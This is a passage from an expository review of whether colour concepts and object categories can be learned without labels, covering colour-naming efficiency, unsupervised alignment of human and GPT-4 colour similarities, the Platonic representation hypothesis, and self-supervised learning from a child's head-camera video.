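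In *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998) found similar comparisons in the statistics of natural light. They photographed twelve scenes of leaves, bark, rocks and streams near Baltimore and Brisbane, each at 43 wavelengths. They calculated how strongly each type of cone would respond to each of 196,608 pixels in daylight. They took the logarithms of the responses, so that doubling a pixel's brightness adds the same amount to all three, and applied PCA. The next table shows the three resulting axes and their shares of the variance, calculated from the standard deviations.

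| Axis | Combination of log responses | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | L + M + S | 0.353 | 96% |
| yellow–blue | L + M − 2S | 0.0732 | 4% |
| red–green | L − M | 0.00745 | 0.04% |

The measured weights were all within a few per cent of these whole numbers. The result also held for patches of three by three pixels. Each patch has 27 numbers and therefore 27 axes, and almost every axis involved only brightness, only yellow–blue or only red–green. Any of the axes could have mixed the three, for instance by contrasting purple with orange.

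Much of this result comes from the eye, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a learner could discover the opponent channels from natural scenes. The L and M cones respond to largely the same wavelengths, so their signals would rise and fall together in almost any light. Ruderman and colleagues checked this by replacing the scenes with imaginary light whose strength varied randomly and independently at every wavelength. The axes were nearly the same, but brightness varied only slightly more than yellow–blue, compared with almost five times as much in the forest scenes. The receptors therefore largely determine the directions of the axes, and the scenes determine how much the light varies along them.

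Some of the result is also due to the method. For any two signals,

covariance of (L + M) and (L − M) = variance of L − variance of M.

The sum and difference of any two signals with equal variance are uncorrelated. If three signals all tend to rise together, PCA's first axis gives them all positive weights. The other axes must be at right angles to it, so each gives some signals positive weights and others negative weights. PCA was therefore bound to find opponent axes of some kind, though not necessarily these two.

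As with the conveyor-belt machine, the result depends on the choice of units. Ruderman and colleagues note that the axes depend crucially on giving the three logarithmic scales equal weight, and that compressing the S scale would no doubt change them. They also point out that there would be a continuum of solutions if the axes did not have to be at right angles. The axes are not fully independent either, since a large change in brightness at the edge of an object often comes with a large change in colour, though not in a predictable direction.

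The match with the nervous system is approximate. Some cells that compare L and M cone signals in coarse patterns respond to brightness in fine patterns. Ruderman and colleagues don't claim that any stage of vision performs PCA.

Their photographs also cast doubt on another way to separate the light from the surface. Maloney and Wandell describe earlier work by Buchsbaum showing that a learner can allow for the light if it knows the average reflectance of the scene. The "grey-world" hypothesis makes this easy by assuming that the average colour hardly differs between scenes. But the forest scenes were on average much yellower than a grey card in the same light, and their average colour varied between scenes about as much as colours typically varied within one. A learner relying on the hypothesis could mistake green leaves for grey ones in green light.

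### Dividing colours into groups

The axes don't explain why people have words such as "red" and "green". In the photographs, the colours form one dense cloud, and the distribution along each axis is close to a bell curve, so there are no gaps to serve as boundaries between named colours.

A clustering algorithm can still divide such a cloud. Yendrikhovskij (2001), in *Computing Color Categories from Statistics of Natural Images*, proposed that colour categories get their structure from the statistics of the colours a person sees over a lifetime. Yendrikhovskij (2000), in *Computing color categories*, tested this idea on 630 natural images. Each colour was a point in CIELUV, a space in which distances roughly match how different colours look to people. The k-means algorithm then chose k centres to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres.

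Suppose there are eight equally common hues, numbered 1 to 8, and k is 2. The best groups are 1–4 and 5–8, even though there is no gap between 4 and 5. If hue 1 becomes ten times as common as the others, the best groups are 1–3 and 4–8. The boundary has moved because distinctions near the common hue now matter more.

Yendrikhovskij reports that the groups from the natural images were generally consistent with the colour categories that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay described in 1969. Berlin and Kay had compared many languages and argued that colour words appear in a rough order, with dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, and then blue. The agreement gives some support to the claim that a learner could find colour categories in unlabelled data. But it's hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the images, because the perceptual space already contains information about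 human vision.

*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes a similar experiment with a more practical goal, which is to find the few colour classes that are most useful for guessing what an object is, such as an apple or a banana, from its average colour. The method had only some success in finding colour classes. It also needed pictures in which people had already labelled the objects, though not their colours.

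In a 2007 study, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal left out the frequencies of colours. As *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* explains, they placed colour chips in CIELAB, another perceptual space, and scored each way of dividing them by how well it kept similar colours together and dissimilar ones apart. If the chips had formed a perfect sphere, rotating the boundaries would never have changed the score, so no position would have been best. The actual shape is irregular, partly because yellow sticks out. The best divisions can therefore have definite positions even if every colour is equally common.

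Regier and colleagues tested divisions into at most six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017) applied the same criterion to larger numbers of categories in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven, the usual number in industrialised societies. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria become important as the number of categories grows. The irregular shape of colour space may therefore explain the first few boundaries better than the later ones.

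### Colour names as compression

The number of categories also needs an explanation, since k-means and Regier's criterion can produce as many as the researcher chooses. *On colour categorization of nature* (Yendrikhovskij, 1998) suggested that a system of categories balances accuracy against simplicity. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) expressed such a balance in bits.

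In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression M of a colour U and chooses a word W for it. A listener then uses the word to estimate the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U).

The first term, the complexity of the vocabulary, is how much information the word carries about the speaker's impression. It is 0 bits if one word covers every colour, and about 8.4 bits if each of 330 equally common colours has its own word. The second term contains the accuracy, which is how much the listener learns about the colour from the word. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to simplicity.

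The formula often favours vague boundaries. Suppose two equally common shades are so alike that someone who sees one gives it a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4. The table compares three ways to name them when β is 5.

| Naming rule | Complexity | Accuracy | F (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one word for both shades | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a separate word for each | 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| the shade's own word 80% of the time, the other word 20% | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

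Separate words are not worth having here, but a tendency to use different words is efficient. This could mean that speakers disagree about shades near a boundary, as people do about turquoise.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the formula with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added data on English, represented each impression as a bell curve around a chip in CIELAB, and found the value of β that best fit each language. The average was about 1.03, at which an extra bit of complexity adds roughly 0.97 bits of accuracy.

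They also had to decide how often speakers need to mention each colour. The next table compares two assumptions about this. Dissimilarity is 0 when the names match those of the efficient system exactly.

| Assumed frequency of colours | Shortfall from the best possible score, in bits | Dissimilarity in all names given | Dissimilarity in the commonest name for each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimated from names in other languages | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
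| all equal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The languages were close to the theoretical limit on either assumption. To test whether almost any sensible vocabulary would come close, Zaslavsky and colleagues rotated each language's boundaries around the hue circle in 39 steps, a method they took from Regier's study. For 93% of the languages, the real system was more efficient than all 39 rotated versions, and for the rest it was more efficient than most of them. This is good evidence that the positions of the boundaries suit the shape of colour space.

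The model also produces a plausible history of colour naming. As β rises, new categories appear one after another, each rarely used at first and later the usual name for some region of colours. The order roughly matches Berlin and Kay's, except that yellow emerges first in the model, before black, white and red, while the simplest vocabularies in the survey have no dominant word for yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these vocabularies may be reasonably efficient but not optimal.

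However, the study has an important limitation as a test of whether colour names follow from unlabelled data. The names matched best under an assumption that used frequencies estimated from colour names. The researchers always tested a language on frequencies estimated from other languages, so they didn't simply fit the answer, but they still relied on how people name colours. They report that frequencies based on image statistics accounted for the data less well. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), a study of words for relatives, makes the related objection that existing applications of the framework often rely on ad hoc choices.

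The chips are also unusual in being as vivid as their hue and lightness allow. Jraissati and Douven point out in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* (2018) that most naming studies have used highly saturated colours, so scientists know little about how people categorise duller ones. In Ruderman's forest scenes, by contrast, the difference between L and M responses typically varied by less than 2%.

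### How often people need each colour

In the example of the eight hues, the boundary would move the same way whether hue 1 was common in the scenery or only in conversation. Researchers can't use a model of colour names to tell these explanations apart without separate evidence about what people talk about.

In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) argued that how often people need to mention a colour was decisive in colour naming. They found that languages convey warm colours, such as reds and yellows, more precisely than cool ones. A listener needs two more bits to identify the right colour chip if a word covers four equally common chips, and four more bits if it covers sixteen. Foreground objects in pictures also tend to have warmer colours than backgrounds, and people presumably talk more about objects.

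Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, showed that this pattern can arise without any effect of need. They replaced each language's colour terms with an equal number of k-means clusters, based only on distances in CIELAB. These artificial vocabularies also conveyed warm colours more precisely. When they gave foreground colours more weight, the precision of each colour in the artificial vocabularies correlated at 0.73 with its precision in real languages. The foreground colours themselves could have a perceptual explanation, because they were generally further from grey and so easier to notice.

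The second half of their analysis did find signs of need. A vocabulary conveys the most information about colour when the need for each colour c satisfies

p(c) ∝ exp(−S(c)),

where S(c) is the listener's average remaining uncertainty when the speaker means c. In such a vocabulary, the colours people mention most are also the ones they communicate most precisely. The frequencies of foreground colours fitted this relationship well in real languages, with a correlation of 0.83. Frequencies derived from the k-means vocabularies fitted it poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. Colour space alone therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern.

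This result still leaves a role for scene statistics, since the frequencies came from natural images, but someone had already separated the objects in those images from their backgrounds. A learner that counted every pixel would give most weight to leaves, soil and sky.

Needs may also differ between communities. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, estimated these needs separately for 130 languages. They used only the best example of each colour word, such as the reddest red, and assumed it lies at the average position of the colours people use the word for. They then chose the most even pattern of need that would produce these averages. Averaged over the languages, the need for some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, was up to 36 times the need for others, such as browns and blue or green pastels.

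The estimated needs improved predictions of which chips each word covers, although Twomey and colleagues hadn't used those boundaries in the estimation. The most needed colours correlated with those of conspicuous objects, including ripe fruits that primates eat. Geography and local plant and animal life explained some of the differences between languages. This supports the idea that needs shift the boundaries. But nobody counted how often the speakers mentioned each colour. If something else, such as contact with a neighbouring language, had moved the best examples, its effect would have been included in the estimated needs.

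Researchers disagree about why some languages have one word for green and blue. (Linguists call such a word "grue", but it is unrelated to the time-dependent "grue" of Goodman's riddle.) One proposal was that strong sunlight yellows the lens of the eye, which makes blue harder to distinguish. Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) discuss two objections in *Reply to*, a critique of that proposal. One is that colour constancy should correct for a yellowed lens, just as it corrects for yellow light. The other is that people's communicative needs explain the names more simply.

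### Colour categories before language

If colour categories come from talking about colours, babies shouldn't have them. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) tested this with infants aged four to six months in *Biological origins of color categorization*. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like* reuses their data and describes the procedure. Each infant saw one hue over eight trials and then a new one, and separate groups saw thirteen different pairs of hues. An infant who looks longer at the new hue has noticed that it's different.

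The infants reacted to some new hues and not to others, in a pattern that suggested five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*. Distances in the CIELAB colour space did not predict which new hues the infants preferred to look at, according to a caption from the study reproduced in the lecture notes *Origins of Mind*.

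Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, found a related pattern in infants aged five to seven months. Activity towards the back and side of the brain rose when a picture alternated between green and blue, but not when it alternated between two greens as far apart in colour space as the green and blue.

Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, suggest that these categories may come from the eye's opponent channels. On this view, the channels create breaks in a continuous range of colour, and adults' colour words later form around those breaks. The evidence rules out words as the source of the infants' categories, but it doesn't show that infants are born with them. A four-month-old baby has already seen many colours and could have grouped them without labels, as Yendrikhovskij's program did. All the babies came from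 one culture, so they probably had similar surroundings. Testing babies who had grown up in very different landscapes would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

A study of macaques makes it less convincing that colour categories come from the eye alone. Macaques' visual systems encode colour in the same way as ours, so Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *The origin of color categories* that macaques should share our categories if vision alone produced them. The monkeys had no categories in common. One had a category of its own, which suggests that monkeys can form colour categories but that their eyes don't determine which ones. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared categories require something more, such as language.

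These findings may be compatible. A weak perceptual break between hues could make a baby look longer at a new hue without giving every monkey the same categories. Language could then lead people to agree on boundaries that vision only weakly favours. But the two studies used different species, ages and methods, so this is only one possible explanation.

Even among speakers of one language, agreement can be weak. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania named on average only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile received about eight different names. Yet 74% of the groups of tiles that one person called by the same name lay entirely within a category found in many of the world's languages. The community's words together covered all these categories, though no one person's did. Groups of only one or two tiles are weaker evidence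 of shared categories, because they would often fall within one category by chance.

### Colour words in artificial speakers

Computer scientists have studied what communication contributes to colour naming by training neural networks to exchange messages about colours. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), one network sends a message that another uses to identify a colour. The networks developed vocabularies with a balance of accuracy and complexity very similar to that of human languages. This result depended on the messages being discrete, like words, which limits how much information they can carry. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) combined this kind of communication with iterated learning,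 in which each generation learns its words from the one before.

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on specific biological constraints of humans. This is plausible for the balance between accuracy and complexity, but it may not hold for the positions of the boundaries between colour categories. A more recent paper, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, gives its networks colours as points in CIELAB and takes the frequency of each colour from Zaslavsky's model. The networks receive no colour words, but the CIELAB coordinates already reflect how colours look to people, and the frequencies reflect which colours people's vocabularies convey most precisely.

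## Identifying colours from their relations alone

Carnap hoped to identify each colour by its relations to the others, as a reader might identify a station on a railway map without names. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a table of how different each pair of colours looks to them. The rows are unlabelled, and Bob's are in a different order. If Alice can still correctly match her rows to Bob's, the relations are enough to tell the colours apart.

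### Symmetric and irregular colour spaces

Alice will fail if the colours are too evenly arranged. The six hues in Carnap's construction, for example, form a ring with equal steps between neighbours. All the distances agree if she matches her red with Bob's red, her orange with his orange, and so on. They also agree if she matches her red with his orange, her orange with his yellow, and so on, or if she goes around the ring in the opposite direction. Six starting points and two directions give twelve perfect matchings, and Alice can't tell from the tables which one is correct. A few shared names would be enough to identify it. If Alice and Bob agree on which hue is red, only two matchings remain, and if they also agree on orange, only one does.

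The RGB code that computers use has the same problem. It describes a colour by three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Swapping the red and blue numbers of every colour turns red into blue but leaves the straight-line distance between any two colours unchanged. For example, pure red and pure blue are both 361 from white.

Human colour space is less regular, as the studies of colour naming showed. In CIELAB, the same red is about 115 from white and the same blue about 150. Someone who confused red with blue would therefore get some of the distances wrong.

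The choice of test colours can also make a table irregular. If an experimenter adds one reddish orange to the ring, closer to red than to orange, only one perfect matching is left, because no other part of the ring has colours spaced that way. The colour space is still as symmetric as before. A successful matching therefore shows that the relations among the test colours are distinctive, but the relations across the whole colour space may not be.

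### Matching people without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried to match people's colours in this way. Online, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom had difficulty telling red from green, rated how different pairs of colours looked. The study used 93 colours, which form 4,371 pairs if each is also paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and compared groups rather than individuals.

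For each group, a program placed the 93 colours as points in a space so that the distances between them fitted the ratings as well as possible. This gave a table of distances D for one group and D′ for the other. The program then looked for the matching Γ that minimised

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where Γ_ik is how strongly it matches colour i in the first table with colour k in the second, and the sum covers all choices of i, j, k and l. The sum is small if colours that are far apart in one table correspond to colours that are equally far apart in the other. The method is called Gromov–Wasserstein alignment.

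Suppose Alice has three colours, with distances of 3 between a and b, 4 between b and c, and 5 between a and c. Bob's distances are 5 between x and y, 3 between y and z, and 4 between x and z. Matching a with x, b with y and c with z gives squared differences of 4, 1 and 1. Matching a with y, b with z and c with x makes all three zero, so this is the best matching. If all of Alice's and Bob's distances were 4, every matching would give zero, so no matching would be better than another.

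There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours one to one, too many to check. The program instead starts with a rough matching, in which a colour may be divided among several others, and improves it step by step. Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times with different starting points and settings and kept the result with the smallest sum, although a better one might exist. They looked at which colours the rows stood for only after choosing this result, and then counted the correct matches.

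They repeated the comparison for 20 random pairs of groups of each kind. The table gives the average results.

| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is among the best three | Correct colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| both with typical vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| one of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

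This is strong evidence that the relations among colours can identify them. With 93 colours, some are bound to be similar, and most of the mistakes within each kind of group matched a colour to a similar one.

Two groups of colour-blind people shared a colour structure in which reds and greens lie close together, but it couldn't be matched correctly to that of people with typical vision. Noisy ratings don't explain this, because groups of the same size could be matched when both had the same kind of vision. The two structures were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 between the tables for one colour-blind group and one typical group, compared with 0.88 for a pair of typical groups. But a local difference was apparently enough to make a wrong matching fit better than the right one.

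### What a match says about experience

Some journalists took the result to mean that people have the same experience of red. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* objects to this reading. Suppose Bob's experiences of red and blue were the reverse of Alice's, and all the similarities stayed the same. His table would be identical to hers, so the program would match his red sample with hers and not detect the reversal. An irregular colour space makes such an exchange impossible within one set of experiences, but Bob might have a different set with the same relations. Kawakita and colleagues agree that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

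Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, raise a similar doubt about a study of children and adults. They argue that noisier answers from younger children explain the apparent differences between age groups. Doubt about whether people experience colours the same way matters less for a theory of concepts, because if Alice and Bob can match all their colours, they can understand each other's colour words whether or not red feels the same to both.

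Pooling is a more serious limitation here. A table averaged over 128 people might be regular in ways that no individual's table is. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, fitted a separate three-dimensional layout to each participant's judgements of 58 colours to look for differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that their method would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person. A University of Tokyo press release about the study says that matching individuals remains to be done.

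### People and language models

A language model is a network that learns to predict text. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same 93 colours on the same 0-to-7 scale that people had used. They gave each colour as a hex code, which writes its three RGB numbers as six characters (pure red is #FF0000). They then matched the models' tables of ratings with the average ratings of all participants with typical vision, and for comparison did the same with distances calculated from RGB and CIELAB.

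| Compared with people | Correlation between tables | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 |

GPT-4's remarkable result doesn't mean that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another, because the 51% in the earlier table came from groups of 128 participants, whose averages are noisier than the average of all 426.

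CIELAB's correlation with people's ratings was nearly as high as GPT-4's, yet it did little better than chance at identifying the colours, and its mistakes were not just confusions between neighbouring shades. One possible reason is that the CIELAB distance formula was designed for small differences, whereas most of the 93 colours are far apart. The irregularities of human colour space seem so slight that they can identify the colours only if two tables agree closely. The result is also a reason for caution about studies of colour naming that rely on CIELAB to measure how colours look.

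GPT-4 can't have just calculated distances from the numbers in the hex codes, since the RGB distances didn't match. It must have learned something about how colours look from its training data, which included images as well as text. Kawakita and colleagues point out that they had access only to GPT-4's answers, not to its internal representation of colour, and that the people and the models probably shared an English-language background.

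### Colours that occur together

A learner could also try to work out the similarities from how often colours occur near each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They divided the possible RGB values into a grid of shades and sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that were at most four pixels apart. For shades a and b, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

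PMI(a,b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If shades a and b each make up 10% of the pixels and neighbouring pixels are independent, 1% of neighbouring pairs will have a first and b second. If the actual share is 4%, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If it is 0.25%, the PMI is about −1.4. The researchers treated a high PMI as a small distance and arranged the shades in three dimensions to fit these distances.

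The layout roughly resembled the arrangement of the same colours in CIELAB, probably because nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, where the shade changes gradually. A dark blue pixel is more likely to be next to a lighter blue one than next to a yellow one. The calculation treated each shade as only a name, as Garrabrant's method does, without using the distances between RGB values. Similarity between shades, which Carnap took as given, can therefore be derived from counts of which shades occur together.

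Huh and colleagues then repeated the exercise with text, following earlier work by Abdou and colleagues. They put 20 colour words into phrases such as "The color red" and recorded how two language models represented them internally. The distances between these representations also gave a layout that roughly resembled CIELAB.

These results are weaker than the matching of people in one respect, because comparing each layout with CIELAB required knowing which colours corresponded. The researchers rotated, resized and, if necessary, reflected each layout to bring corresponding colours as close together as possible. The layouts show that the similarities are roughly right, but Kawakita and colleagues' result for CIELAB shows that rough similarity may not be enough to identify colours without labels.

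### Colour words as labels

One objection to the results with language models is that text already contains colour words. In a narrow sense, these words aren't labels, because for a language model the word "red" is part of the observation. But the people who wrote the text had already divided colours into categories and often described how they were related, for instance by calling teal a greenish blue. Web pages also list hex codes beside colour names. A model that learns from such text can recover human colour concepts without discovering them.

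The objection is strongest against the experiment with 20 colour words, because the words supplied the categories and the models only had to arrange them. It also applies to some extent to GPT-4's ratings. It doesn't apply to the experiment with pixels, which used no words, although that experiment produced a layout of shades and not a set of categories.

Colour words might have influenced the people too, since they shared a language and two shades may seem more alike if they have the same name. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* simulated learning in the brain, giving two shades of green the same label and two shades of blue different labels, as Russian does. The network came to represent the two greens as markedly similar. But shared words can't fully explain why people's tables matched, because colour-blind people use the same colour words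 and their tables did not match those of people with typical vision. They didn't match GPT-4's either, which suggests that GPT-4 had learned how colours look to most people who write about them.

### The claim that networks converge

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text, and they think colour is an example of this convergence. They call their proposal the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of a deeper reality.

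The argument starts with a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. The network represents each observation as a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists is their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Under certain conditions, the best possible network makes this similarity equal to the PMI plus a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions should then learn the same similarities.

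The condition fails if a red ball and a blue ball have the same description, "a ball". Huh and colleagues accept that their argument is strictly valid only when each kind of data contains all the information about the events. They note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. In more realistic cases, they expect two networks to agree only as far as their data overlap. The theorems about natural latents have a similar limit, since they concern only information that several observations share.

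*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations resemble one another but finds the Platonic explanation unclear. It argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. The PMI formula is more definite, but someone must decide what counts as an event and how close two events must be to count as occurring together. In the colour experiment, the limit was four pixels, and a different limit could have produced different similarities.

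### Evidence for and against convergence

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten similar pictures. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average, where chance would give about 0.01. The researchers left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

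Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such a small collection can show only coarse agreement. If it contains only a few cars, both networks will pick the same ones as neighbours of a car. In a larger collection, the vision network might pick cars in the same pose while the language model picks captions about the same model of car. For one pair of networks, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. The test gets much stricter as the collection grows because it still counts only ten neighbours, but two vision networks continued to agree under the same change. Koepke and colleagues also found that the gains from better language models level off for recent ones.

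*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two other reasons why networks can seem more alike than they are. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, so networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 chances to get a high score by luck. Larger networks also get higher scores on some measures because they represent each item with more numbers. The paper estimated these effects by shuffling how items were paired between networks and recalculating the scores. Correcting for the effects removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure. Networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

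Networks may share more overall structure than this suggests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) points out that such comparisons change both the scale and the kind of measure, since the overall measures depend on exact distances and the local ones don't. When it compares only relations between items, agreement survives the correction at both scales and generally grows with the capacity of the networks. Agreement weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely.

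The studies therefore agree fairly well that networks share more about which things are alike than about how alike they are. This matters for colours because Gromov–Wasserstein alignment relies on distances. Colour may also be an unusually favourable case. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare how people judged materials by sight with how they described them in words. The two matched by broad category but not item by item. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Schnaus and colleagues that did match images with language without any examples of correct pairs, but only on small collections with restricted categories.

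### Human-made data

Networks might agree closely because their training data reflects a human view of the world, rather than because of the structure of the world itself. People choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, and they design cameras to record the colours that human eyes can distinguish. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often want their systems to resemble people and may select designs that do.

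The convergence is not trivial despite this objection, because a vision network has to find regularities in pixels, and many different regularities would fit the same photographs. But the objection limits what the convergence can show about learners in general, because the networks don't provide independent evidence. Koepke and colleagues cite a finding by Hadgi and colleagues that alignment was weaker for networks trained only on three-dimensional data, unless the researchers carefully selected which part of the representation to compare.

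Colour provides a clear test of the objection. A camera with an additional ultraviolet sensor would record differences between flowers that look identical to people. A network trained on its pictures could learn a good set of similarities between colours, but the results for colour-blind people suggest its colours might not match ours.

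## Everyday object categories learned from unlabelled images and video

Three numbers are enough to describe a colour, but dogs, chairs and keys vary in far more ways. Pixel by pixel, a photo of a black dog on a sofa may match a photo of a black cat on the same sofa better than it matches one of a white dog on a lawn. A learner can find dogs in unlabelled pictures only if it has some guide to which differences to ignore.

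### Learning from two copies of one picture

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on targets that a program makes from the data themselves, with no human labels. A masked autoencoder, for instance, hides most of a picture, often 75% of it, and the network has to fill in the rest. Another widely used method, DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, works as follows:

1. The program makes several distorted copies of a picture. It crops them at random, mirrors some, shifts their colours, turns some grey and blurs others.
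2. Two networks of the same design, the student and the teacher, receive different copies. For each copy, they output a list of probabilities over a large number of unnamed slots.
3. The program adjusts the student so that its list comes closer to the teacher's.
4. It then moves the teacher's internal numbers slightly towards the student's and goes on to other pictures.

The quantity that the student's training reduces is

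−Σ t_k log s_k,

where t_k and s_k are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to slot k. Suppose there are three slots and the teacher's list is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the student's list is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the sum is 0.97. If it changes to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), the sum falls to 0.66. The networks could also reach agreement by giving the same answer for every picture. DINO discourages this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no slot dominates, and by sharpening the teacher's probabilities, so that they don't all become equal.

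Nobody tells the networks what the slots stand for, but the list of distortions reflects a good deal of human knowledge. Mirroring a picture of a dog still leaves a picture of a dog, but it turns a "b" into a "d". Shifting the colours rewards a network for giving the same output for a red ball and a recoloured copy, so this training works against a concept of colour. The distortions resemble the picture pairs in the disentanglement experiments, where researchers chose which factors to hold constant. They are a much weaker hint than a label, since the same list applies to every picture and mentions no category.

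What a network learns also depends on how people take photographs. If a photographer has put a dog in the middle of the frame, two random crops will probably both show parts of the dog. Two crops from an arbitrary view of a kitchen might show a kettle and a chair leg, and a network that learns to match them may learn about kitchens instead of kettles. ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, provides a further hint because its makers searched the web for pictures of named categories, so even a network that never receives the names trains on pictures that people selected by category.

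### Video from a child's head camera

Video from a camera on a child's head avoids much of this selection. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used recordings from three children aged between 6 and 31 months, mostly made for an hour or two a week. The recordings total 194 hours for child S, 141 for A and 137 for Y. Sampled at five frames a second, they gave nine million images.

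Most of the networks were vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches, process every patch by the same rules and build up more complex features in layers. These design choices are inductive biases, but very general ones, with no information about objects, animals or people. The transformers even started without information about which patches were next to each other.

Orhan and Lake compared three self-supervised methods, of which DINO did best and the masked autoencoder worst. They then used DINO to train the same transformer on different collections and tested it on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places and marking where an object is in a picture. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the score of the network trained on all of ImageNet.

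| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| all of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| all three children | 70.2 |
| child S | 69.7 |
| a tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| child A | 66.5 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| child Y | 64.5 |
| none (random internal numbers) | 18.6 |

The averages have standard errors of about six to eight points, so most of the differences in the middle of the table mean little. But the three children's networks performed very similarly, and all did far better than the untrained network. The three children's recordings total only about 40 days of waking life, and a real child also hears, touches and chooses what to look at. More data would no doubt improve the scores, though nobody knows by how much.

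The children's networks were more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet, including on one of the nine tasks, which used 50 objects filmed against eleven backgrounds. A read-out learned to recognise the objects against six of the backgrounds and was tested on the other five. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet also responded more to backgrounds, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner must see objects in many different places before it can separate them from their surroundings. This is another case of Carnap's companionship difficulty, like the cows that always stand on grass.

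### What a labelled test can read out

The networks were trained without category names, but nearly all the tests used labels. In a typical test, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear read-out on top of it. The read-out gives each category a score by multiplying each number in the network's description of a picture by a weight learned from labelled pictures and adding up the results. It then chooses the category with the highest score.

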